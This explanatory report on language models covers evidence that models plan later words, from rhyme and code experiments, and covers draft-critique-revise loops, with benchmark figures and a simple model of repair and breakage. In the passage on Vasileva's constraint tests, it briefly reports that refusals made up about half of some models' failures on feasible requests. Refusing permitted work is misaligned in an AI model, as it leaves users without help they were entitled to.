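A successful probe shows that information about a later word is present, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far ahead, although continuing the series requires no plan. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the text changes.

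Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning. The internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word, which they call *forward planning*. It must also cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to it, which they call *backward planning*. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would probably have written "is" without that representation, so the example shows no backward planning.

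### The rabbit and the habit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the best-known evidence that a model meets both conditions. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected the model to write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. To check, they broke its internal activity into *features*, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also raised the probability of the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

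When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit". When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They also added the feature for either "green" or "rabbit" in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. Changing the features had this effect only at the line break.

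The evidence is strong for this model and task, but the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. Its tools may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan. The method captures only part of the model's computation, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because the model's internals are private. Several groups have since looked for the same behaviour in open models, which anyone can inspect.

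### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The rhyme works, but the researchers found no sign that the model had chosen it in advance. Features for "habit" affected the text only at the last word. There, features for the sound of the rhyme combined with features for compulsion, prompted by "had to grab". Nobody could tell this improvised line from a planned one without looking inside the model.

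The same small model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which Python numbers as item 1. The code had to name the list, then have a comma, then specify item 1. A feature for "1" was active before the comma. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so it left out the sorting rule and failed the test. In another task, the model planned the "2" in a formula containing n + 2, and suppressing the feature for "2" led it to start a different, incorrect program. The model switched between planning and improvising from task to task, and even from one token to the next.

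Hanna and Ameisen studied how planning changes with model size in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, using versions with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest test, a model completed a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows it. Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". The 14-billion model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and features for words like "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases where a model had failed made it more likely. Even the mid-sized models, which often failed, had such features.

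The models did little planning when writing rhymes. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it mostly began its second line with little planning and looked back to the first line for the sound it needed only near the end. When the researchers changed the stored rhyme, the larger models often switched to the new one, which is forward planning. However, the words in between led to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. There were some hints of local planning, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Planning several tokens ahead was rare even in the largest model the researchers examined this way.

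*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers averaged a model's internal states over lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's state as it processed a new first line. This *steering* changed the rhyme of the second line. For example, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

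Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in the second line prepared for the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line favoured it. In question answering, steering towards a different noun changed the article before it from "an" to "a" or the reverse in all 23 models. They conclude that implicit planning is universal and occurs even in models with one billion parameters.

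Whether this is planning depends on what counts as a plan. Steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but that word already determines the rhyme. Changing its internal representation is a little like replacing the word in the prompt, so a model that improvises and looks back for the rhyme would also respond. The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it comes after the rhyme word and before the new line. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The missing-word test is better evidence of backward planning, but the effect may be limited to the last few words of the line. In Gemma2 9B, the two components that carry the rhyme forward usually affected word choice only near the end.

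Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether information about the coming rhyme was only present at the line break or also used. They studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the rhyme from the internal state at the line break, and the signal was stronger in the larger models of all three families.

They then ran two prompts whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the internal state at the line break from one run into the other. If the model relied on that state, its second line should have switched to the other rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched reliably, in 63% of cases at the most effective layer. The other models' rhymes hardly changed, although a probe could read the rhyme information from their state at the line break. Those models drew the sound from the first line's last word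 when they reached the rhyme, so copying the state at that word did change their rhymes.

In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moved from the rhyme word to the line break about halfway through the network, and Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, which copy information between positions. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a margin of error from 48% to 78%. A second experiment, which used steering and more data, gave the same overall result for the largest model in each family.

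Size alone does not explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B but did not use the line break. Ma and Rui don't know whether the cause is the models' design or their training. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan late in training, after simpler ways of improving their predictions run out. Teacher forcing reduces the need to plan, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" still sees the correct "an" before it predicts the next word. Reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own choices, may encourage more planning. Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in instruction-tuned models than in the same models before instruction tuning.

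### How far ahead do the plans reach?

The plans in these experiments cover a line of verse, a short phrase or an expression in code. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the second rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, their probes became less accurate with each token further ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequency. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that when Llama and Qwen models wrote lists of random values, values further ahead were also harder to predict from the model's internal state.

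To plan a 5,000-word document in advance, a model would have to settle the order of the argument and divide the facts among the sections. Rhyme experiments provide little evidence about whether it can do that. A probe that fails to find the next eight words could also miss a vaguer plan, such as an intention to discuss costs near the end. Newer and larger models may plan further ahead than the ones in these studies, which include Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, and open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

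A model is also guided by the text it has already written. In the experiment with random values, later values became much more predictable as the model's own output accumulated. By the end, the internal states accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the coming values for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. An opening paragraph that promises to compare two heating systems on price and noise has a similar effect, because the model can refer to it while writing every later section. This makes a long text more coherent, but it also commits the model to the structure set by its opening. With a written outline (discussed in a later section of this report), the model or its user can change that structure before the text depends on it.

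## How does a draft-critique-revise loop work, and why does it suit tasks with several goals?

The reviser in a revision loop works from a complete draft, so the loop does not depend on a model's ability to plan far ahead. The best-known version is Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it back to Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a model evaluates its answers against written principles.

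### The Self-Refine algorithm

Self-Refine uses one model for every step, with no extra training. It needs three prompts, for drafting, critique and rewriting, each with a few worked examples. Each example in the rewriting prompt shows a request, a flawed answer, a critique of that answer and a better answer.

If M is the model, x the request, yₜ the version after t rounds and fₜ the critique of that version, the steps are:

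- Drafting: y₀ = M(drafting prompt, x)
- Critique: fₜ = M(critique prompt, x, yₜ)
- Rewriting: yₜ₊₁ = M(rewriting prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

The critic receives only the request and the latest version. The reviser also receives every earlier version and critique. Madaan and colleagues kept this history in the prompt so that the model would not repeat its mistakes, which makes the rewriting prompt longer with each round.

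The program checks after each critique whether to stop. It can stop after a fixed number of rounds, or when the critique contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score. The researchers allowed at most four rounds, so the longest loop has nine model calls: one draft, four critiques and four rewrites. The output is normally the last version.

They wanted critiques to be specific, pointing to particular words or lines, and actionable, proposing a change. In one example, a program added up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The critic wrote that this was slow and suggested the formula n(n+1)/2, and the reviser replaced the loop with the formula. For the email to Priya, "make it politer" would be generic feedback. A specific and actionable critique would point out that the last sentence reads like an order and suggest replacing it with a request to bring the form.

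### What the 2023 experiments found

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4. In sentiment reversal, the model rewrote a positive review as a negative one or the reverse. In constrained generation, it had to write sentences containing 20 to 30 given words. The other tasks were replying in a conversation, making programs faster, making programs easier to read, solving school mathematics problems and inventing acronyms for titles. The table gives the single-pass score, then the loop score.

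| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Constrained generation | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Code readability | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Acronyms | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Code optimisation | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
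| Mathematics | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The scores measure different things. In mathematics the score is the share of problems solved, and in code optimisation it is the share of programs that became faster. For dialogue, sentiment reversal and acronyms, GPT-4 compared the single-pass output with the loop's output and chose the one it preferred. Each score is the share of these comparisons that one side won, and any remainder is ties. GPT-4's own dialogue scores were 25.4 for the single pass and 74.6 for the loop. The judge therefore preferred the loop's reply about three times out of four, but we can infer little from this about how much better the reply was.

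The researchers also judged some outputs themselves, without knowing which method had produced them. For GPT-4's dialogue replies, they preferred the loop in 54% of cases and the single pass in 16%, and called the rest equal. They reported that GPT-4's verdicts as a judge matched human preferences in 68% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. The human judgements therefore also favour the loop, though they include many ties where the AI judge picked a winner.

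For sentiment reversal, the researchers also used a standard classifier to label each text as positive or negative. GPT-3.5's single-pass output already had the requested sentiment in all cases when the target was positive and in 92% when it was negative, compared with 93.6% for the loop. The loop's advantage with the judge must therefore have come mostly from stronger and more vivid wording.

The baseline was a single answer, so the loop could use up to nine calls to the baseline's one. In the study's one check on this, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each request, and human judges still tended to prefer the loop's output to all four. Later researchers gave both methods the same budget, as a later section describes.

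The loop barely improved results in mathematics because the critic rarely found anything to fix. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. A solution may have an error in only one line, which can be hard to spot when the reasoning looks consistent. When the researchers indicated which answers were wrong, GPT-3.5 improved by 4.8 percentage points and GPT-4 by 0.7, since GPT-4 had few errors left.

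### How much the critique and each round add

To see whether the critique mattered, the researchers replaced it with generic feedback or had the model rewrite its answer without any feedback. ChatGPT's score on sentiment reversal was 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The differences were smaller in code optimisation (27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, in the same order) and in acronym generation with GPT-3.5 (56.4, 54.0 and 48.0).

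Most of the gain came in the first round. In constrained generation, the average score over the three models was 29.0 for the draft, then 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 after one, two and three rounds. The gains of 11.3, 6.4 and 3.0 points roughly halved each time, and if that had continued, the score would have levelled off at about 53. In code optimisation, the score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round and by only 0.9 points in each of the next two.

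Part of the loop's gain in constrained generation came from a weak drafting prompt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran the task. With the original prompts, the score rose from 53.0 in a single pass to 61.1 after a loop of seven calls. With a more informative drafting prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and running the loop on those drafts lowered the score to 75.1.

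The original drafting prompt gave examples of short word lists, each with a sentence that used the words. The critique prompt explicitly asked which words were missing, so the model was told the goal clearly only after it had written its draft. A user with many requirements should therefore state all of them in the first request and use the loop to fix whatever the model still misses.

### Why several goals favour revision

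The tasks with large gains mostly had several goals. In dialogue, the critic scored each reply on ten qualities, including whether it was relevant, informative, engaging and safe. In constrained generation, each of the 20 to 30 words was a separate requirement. Madaan and colleagues suggest that this task gained so much because a first attempt has many chances to leave one out.

When a task has many requirements, a single pass can miss any of them. A miss is often easy to see in the finished draft, since noticing that a sentence lacks a word is much easier than writing a sentence with 25 required words. The reviser can then fix the miss and keep everything else. By contrast, a mathematics problem usually has one goal, a correct answer, and checking the answer can be nearly as hard as finding it.

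As a made-up example, suppose a single pass meets each requirement with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all n requirements is then 0.9ⁿ. The request for the email to Priya had about seven requirements: the new date, the time, the room, the form, a polite tone, the length and no invented facts. A single pass would meet all seven 48% of the time. The chance falls to 35% with 10 requirements and 12% with 20.

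Now add one round, in which the critic and reviser repair a share r of the misses and accidentally break a share b of the requirements that the draft had met. The probability p that the text meets a given requirement becomes

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r

If the revision round fixes 60% of the unmet requirements and breaks 1% of the met ones, p, the chance of meeting each requirement, rises from 0.9 to 0.951. The chance of meeting all of them rises from 35% to about 60% with 10 requirements, and from 12% to about 37% with 20.

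An alternative is to write two separate drafts and have a perfect checker pick one that meets every requirement, if either does. This succeeds about 58% of the time with 10 requirements, nearly as often as the loop, but only 23% of the time with 20. Each new draft has to meet every requirement from scratch. With 10 requirements, about 60% of failing drafts miss exactly one, and starting over discards a draft that already met the other nine.

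The result depends heavily on how often the round breaks hits. If it breaks 5% of them instead of 1%, p rises only to 0.915, and full success reaches 41% with 10 requirements and 17% with 20. Most of the gain disappears because the draft has nine hits that could break for every miss that could be repaired. At a breakage rate of about 6.7%, the round produces no gain.

With a better draft, a round of critique and revision can break even fewer of the requirements the draft already meets before it stops helping. If the draft meets 97% of its requirements, the limit is about 1.9% of those it meets. Huang and colleagues may have reached this limit when they ran the loop on their better drafts.

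Each further round brings a smaller gain, as in the Self-Refine experiments, because fewer misses remain. With 1% breakage, the chance of meeting all 10 requirements would reach 74% after two rounds. It would never exceed about 85%, because at that level each round breaks as many requirements as it repairs. With 5% breakage, the limit would be about 45%.

### When the goals conflict

The calculation assumes that revising a draft to meet one requirement doesn't affect the others. When goals conflict, a revision that meets one requirement can violate another, so the draft can get worse.

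In the Self-Refine study's acronym task, for example, the critic scored each acronym from 1 to 5 on ease of pronunciation, ease of spelling, fit with the title, positive associations and how well known it was. For one title, the successive versions were USTACCSF (11 out of 25), TACC-SIM (17), TACCSF (12) and TACC-SIMF (17). In the third version, the pronunciation score fell from 4 to 1 and the spelling score from 4 to 2. The second and third rewrites together brought no net improvement in the total score.

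For this task, Madaan and colleagues had the loop return the highest-scoring version instead of the last one. This prevents a late mistake from reaching the user if the scores are reliable, but here the model that wrote the acronyms also scored them. An outside check would be safer where one exists.

The email to Priya has a milder conflict. Asking for the signed form makes it more complete and apologizing makes it more polite, but both add words. A reviser that handles each comment separately could make both changes and exceed 100 words. Giving the reviser all the requirements together, including those the draft already meets, helps prevent this.

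### How current models handle many requirements

Newer models still miss requirements when a request contains many. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) added between one and ten compatible instructions, such as including a keyword or using bullet points, to each of 216 writing tasks, and used a program to check whether models followed them. For all ten models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the chance of following every instruction fell steadily as the number grew, although success on individual instructions stayed fairly high. In a similar test, the researchers added style rules to Python programming tasks. The share of programs that worked stayed about the same as the rules increased, but the chance of following all the rules fell. The models kept to the main task and dropped side requirements, and a critic with a list of the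 requirements can look for such faults.

The critic needs to be strict, however. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the texts instead of a program, it passed 82% of those with five instructions, although only 57% had followed all five. Such a lenient model would let many faulty drafts through as the critic in a loop.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested whether the misses are independent, as the calculation assumes. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, wrote texts under 1 to 12 constraints of 36 types, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter, and programs did all the checking. The correlation between failures on two constraints averaged only 0.067, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always fail together.

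The exceptions were constraints that depended on the same feature of the text. For example, a wrong number of sentences broke every constraint that involved sentences, and pairs of those constraints had correlations of about 0.5. Fixing one constraint can also affect another, since a reviser that adds a sentence to include a missing word changes the sentence count.

The calculation is also too optimistic because it holds the success rate for each requirement at 0.9 however many there are. In Vasileva's data, the average success rate on a single constraint was about 72%, and each additional constraint multiplied it by 0.922. With eight constraints, the models met each one 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time. These averages combine strong and weak models, so multiplying the eight individual rates does not give the rate for meeting all eight. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met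 all the constraints more than half the time when given up to six. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer.

Some of these failures had little to do with juggling constraints. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on feasible requests were refusals. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, because its reasoning had been using up the space. The constraints are also more artificial than those in most real requests. A test with real requests came closer to the calculation's assumptions. Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, collected 302 requests that people had sent to AI assistants, with an average of 3.5 constraints each. GPT-4 met 91.9% of the individual constraints. If it had met each constraint independently at that rate, it would have fully satisfied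 about 74% of the requests. It fully satisfied 78.8%.

More recent tests suggest that the type of requirement matters as much as the number. *ComplexIF* (2026) covers conversations in which constraints build up over several turns. When a program could check the constraints, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all of them 48.4% of the time, and the average across 14 models was 25.1%. For requirements that users routinely state, such as keeping a persona or staying within a scope, the models met 90.6% of the individual items.

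Long lists of constraints also hurt weaker models more. *LIFT* (2026) attaches constraints to particular sections of a document. Constraints elsewhere in the document had only a mild effect on leading models such as GPT-5.5, but smaller models kept getting worse as these accumulated. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), nearly all models did clearly worse with more than 15 constraints, and most followed those at the start of the list more reliably than those at the end. A critic that checks the list one item at a time should be less likely to neglect the end.

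Introducing requirements one at a time can also help. *SWE-IF* (2025) compares giving a model all the instructions for a programming task at once with spreading them over several turns of editing. With three or more instructions, most leading models met all of them less than half the time. They did better over several turns, where they could make targeted changes for each new instruction.

### Revision loops on requests with many requirements

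Ferraz and colleagues built a loop called DeCRIM ("decompose, critique and refine") for requests with several constraints. A model first splits the request into separate constraints. A critic then checks the draft against each one, and the reviser rewrites the draft only if the critic finds one that the draft doesn't meet. The reviser rewrote the drafts for about a quarter of the requests, so most good drafts were not at risk of being made worse.

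They tested the loop with Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the 302 real requests. A single pass with a reminder to follow all the constraints met them all in 76.8% of cases, and Self-Refine raised this only to 77.2%. When Mistral both drew up the list of constraints and acted as critic, the score was 75.2%, slightly worse than the single pass. It was 80.5% with a version of Mistral that the researchers had trained as a critic, and 93.7% with a list that people had verified and the much stronger GPT-4-Turbo as critic. The last figure is an upper limit, because GPT-4-Turbo also judged the results, so the loop was revising towards the judge's own verdicts. On a separate set of artificial constraints, with a program as both critic and judge, the score rose from 60.1% to 80.4%.

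In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in newer models. They collected 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields, each with a checklist of about ten items, and let 34 models revise their answers over five turns. An answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met every item. The models did not see the checklist, and revising without help barely changed the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 18.7% to 20.8%.

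Their data also allow a rough comparison with the rates in the calculation. In the first unaided revision by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, 2.6% of all judgements changed from correct to incorrect, and 1.4% changed from incorrect to correct. The revision therefore broke about 6% of the correct judgements and repaired about 3% of the incorrect ones. A model that isn't told what to look for falls far short of the calculation's 60% repair rate.

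When Lee and colleagues told the models which checklist items they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 81.7% after one revision and 98.4% after four. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the full checklist but not told which items it had missed, rose from 29.5% to 70.7% after one revision and to 75.8% by the end. Some of this gain must come from the checklist, which lists what a good answer contains. The experiment does not show how well Gemini would have done if the first request had included the checklist, but the results of Huang and colleagues suggest that it might then have needed less revision.

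An explicit list is therefore a large part of why a loop works on these tasks. Most users do not supply one, but a model can extract it from the request, as in DeCRIM. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) similarly concludes that self-correction without outside help still has some value for explicit, checkable constraints but largely fails on open-ended reasoning.

Revision does not always help, even when the constraints are explicit. Vasileva gave three models their own output and asked them to check and revise it once. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by 11.5 percentage points and GPT-5.5 by 3.7, while Claude 4.7 Opus did not improve. Many of the constraints required exact counting, which a model without a word counter can get wrong both when it writes and when it checks. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), discussed in the next section, examines what happens when the feedback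 is exact.

Fresh samples also did worse than the calculation predicts. Vasileva had three models each write five answers to every request and counted a success if any of the five met every constraint. This gave about two-fifths of the improvement expected from independent samples. The five texts were almost always different, but a model tended to fail on the same requests each time. The 58% and 23% for two fresh drafts are therefore probably too high for real models.

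## Which step limits the loop, the critique or the rewrite?

A round of revision can fail because the critic overlooks a fault, or because the reviser reads about the fault and does not fix it. The calculation in the previous section used one repair rate, r, for the share of unmet requirements that a round fixes. That rate is the product of two others:

r = f · c

Here f is the share of faults that the critic reports, and c is the share of reported faults that the reviser fixes. If the critic reports 60% of the faults and the reviser fixes 90% of those, the loop repairs 54% of all faults. If the reviser fixes only 30%, a better critic helps much less, since raising f from 60% to 90% raises the repair rate only from 18% to 27%.

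The reviser also controls most of b, the share of met requirements that the round breaks. In the earlier example with ten requirements, a draft met all of them 35% of the time. A strong reviser that fixes 90% of reported faults and breaks 1% of met requirements raises that rate to 57% with the weaker critic and 75% with the better one. A weak reviser that fixes 30% and breaks 5% lowers it to 29%, even if the critic reports every fault.

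Many researchers consider the critique the limiting step. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* calls feedback quality the main bottleneck because reasoning improves when a separately trained critic replaces the model's own critique. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* similarly concludes from dozens of papers that a loop is only as good as its source of feedback. But in two 2026 experiments that tested the steps separately, the rewrite often mattered more.

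### Changing the size of one model at a time

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, ran one-round loops with six Qwen3 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and four Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion). They varied the model size at one step and used the largest model for the other two. The table shows the gap between the best and worst results as the size changed, first for Qwen3 and then for Gemma 3. The gaps are in percentage points, except for the story task, where they are in GPT-4's ratings of how well a missing sentence fitted.

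| Task | Drafting | Critique | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 / 24.0 | 9.0 / 8.0 | 32.0 / 34.0 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 / 25.1 | 8.0 / 6.3 | 23.4 / 16.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 / 27.6 | 3.9 / 5.8 | 13.4 / 17.5 |
| Making programs faster | 28.0 / 37.5 | 4.0 / 5.0 | 50.0 / 17.0 |
| Completing a story | 2.8 / 2.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 5.6 / 4.4 |

The critic's size mattered least in every row. With Qwen3, the reviser's size mattered most on every task. With Gemma 3, the drafting model's size mattered more than the reviser's on three of the five tasks.

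Yang and colleagues compared a loop using the smallest critic, which had 0.6 billion parameters, with one in which the reviser rewrote the draft without any critique. The small critic added between 4.6 and 11.1 percentage points on the first four tasks and about 4 points on the story rating, so the gain did not come merely from a second attempt.

There is other evidence that even a weak critique can help. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), a separate critique step improved mathematics results in most settings. The clearest gain was for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose score rose from 27.5% to 32.5% on one set of competition problems. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a critic that solved only 40% of another set alone raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75%. These are small gains on small tests, but the second shows that a critic can be worse at the task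 than the model it criticises and still help.

In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a larger critic found an error that a smaller one missed. A user wanted to meet Ronald for 75 minutes between 9:30 and 11:30, and then Nancy, elsewhere in the city, for 30 minutes between 11:15 and 12:00. The draft scheduled Ronald for 9:30–10:30 and Nancy for 10:50–11:20. The 0.6-billion-parameter critic flagged that Ronald's meeting was 15 minutes too short. The 32-billion-parameter critic also flagged that Nancy's meeting began before she was free.

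A reviser that acted only on the smaller critic's comment would end Ronald's meeting at 10:45. With the same 20-minute gap, it would start Nancy's at 11:05, still ten minutes too early. The plan would score zero, because this task accepts only plans with no violations. But the reviser also sees the original request, so a large reviser may notice Nancy's hours itself. This may be one reason the critic's size had so little effect.

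Another reason is that the critics differed less than their sizes suggest. Yang and colleagues graded samples of critiques by hand and found that, on the logic puzzles, 70% of the large critic's comments and 64% of the small critic's were free of misleading advice. The large critic's main advantage was finding more errors, and the reviser did not always use the extra comments to improve the answer.

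A small reviser could make answers worse. With drafts and critiques from the 32-billion-parameter model, the revised answers scored worse than the unrevised drafts in 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size. The researchers read 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had spoiled an answer. In 41 of them, the critique contained no misleading advice, but the reviser changed correct parts of the answer while trying to apply it. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the 32-billion reviser did not follow.

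### When a program reports every error

Yang and colleagues' critics were all imperfect, so some failures of the loop were still failures of the critique. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* rules out such failures by using a program as the critic. After each version, the program lists every remaining violation of the same rules that decide whether the text passes, so f is 1. The model can rewrite up to eight times, and the loop stops at the first version that passes.

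The researchers gave 19 models three types of task, with 480 tasks of each type. Exact-length tasks required a precise number of words, from 10 to 500, and a few specified words or phrases. Lexical tasks required certain words, sometimes at a given position or at the end of a sentence. Compositional tasks fixed the number of sentences and either banned some words or limited the length of each sentence.

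Averaged over the three types, final success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviser's effect is clearest on the exact-length tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved after each number of rewrites.

| Model | Draft | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 71.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
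| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Even the best models almost never hit an exact word count in one pass, but they almost always did when given exact feedback. The weakest model barely improved with feedback of the same quality.

Larger models did not always do better. Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, did far better on exact length than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters. The ranking also depended on the type of constraint. Llama 3.1 70B beat Qwen3.7 Plus by 88% to 43% on exact length, but lost by 43% to 65% on the lexical tasks. The researchers switched thinking off where possible in the models they ran themselves, so the Qwen3 models may do better with thinking on.

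A model that writes better drafts has less to repair, so the researchers also had different models revise identical drafts on 240 exact-length tasks. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in revising 76% of its own drafts, and Qwen3 14B succeeded with 17% of the same drafts. When both revised Qwen's drafts, Llama succeeded with 85% and Qwen with 16%. Llama also beat Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B from identical drafts, and its lead over the three models ranged from 43 to 77 percentage points, so the gap came from the rewriting.

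### How far a reviser moves when told the distance

Word counts make it possible to measure how a model responds to a correction. Let W(yₜ) be the number of words in version t and N the target. The error d and the change a that the next rewrite makes are

dₜ = W(yₜ) − N

aₜ = W(yₜ₊₁) − W(yₜ)

and the next error is dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + aₜ. The first email to Priya had 71 words and a target of 100, so its error was −29. A perfect reviser would add 29 words. One that added 20 would leave the email 9 words short, and one that added 65 would leave it 36 words too long, a larger error than before.

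The researchers used the same set of texts throughout and had a program ask each model to add or delete 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. They plotted the median change each model made against the change requested to get a response curve, which would be a straight diagonal line for a perfect reviser. The curves from 24 texts closely resembled those from 48 other texts, so they reflect stable behavior in each model.

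When asked to add or delete a given number of words, Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction about 90% of the time. Qwen3 8B did so 47% of the time and left the word count unchanged in half of all cases. Qwen3 32B tended to delete too many words and add too few. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change was zero for every request from deleting ten words to adding twenty.

However, a good curve did not guarantee success. Gemma 2 9B's median edits stayed close to the requested size, yet it solved only 30% of the exact-length tasks, while Llama solved 79%. A median can hide many edits that miss by two or three words, and any miss fails an exact-length task. The curves were also of only limited use for predicting edits in real loops. Using a separate curve for each model instead of a shared one cut the average prediction error from 17.5 words to 15.5, but for six of the nine models,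 predicting no change in length was even more accurate.

### Repeated drafts and the dialogue history

Failed loops often repeated an earlier version character for character. This happened at least once in 85% of failures on exact-length tasks, 79% on lexical tasks and 90% on compositional tasks. More than half of the failed exact-length loops ended with three identical versions in a row.

More rounds rarely helped. When the researchers continued 144 failed loops to as many as 32 rewrites, only 12 succeeded, ten of them with Llama 3.1 8B, and 19 ran out of room in the model's context. Loops that had repeated themselves by the fourth rewrite were much less likely to succeed later, even after the researchers adjusted for how far the text still was from its target. This correlation does not show that repetition causes the failure.

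Self-Refine keeps the dialogue history in the reviser's prompt to prevent repeated mistakes, but the history might instead cause them if the model copies what it has already written. To test this, the researchers took 203 exact-length loops in which Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B had begun to repeat itself. They continued each loop twice from the same draft and error report, once with the earlier dialogue and once without it.

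Removing the history made the next version a new text more often, by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. Final success rose far less, from 11% to 22% for Llama and from 3% to 8% for GLM. On the other two types of task, with three models, removing the history changed the share of new texts by between −61 and +36 points, and in eight of nine combinations it changed final success by six points or less. Part of the reason is that when a model repeats its draft at the first rewrite, deleting the history recreates the prompt that produced the repeat. The same text came out again in 199 of 209 such cases.

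Shortening the history may not help either. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that summarising earlier attempts could lower a model's success rate, so developers need to test the effect of trimming on their own model and task.

### Hints on questions with one right answer

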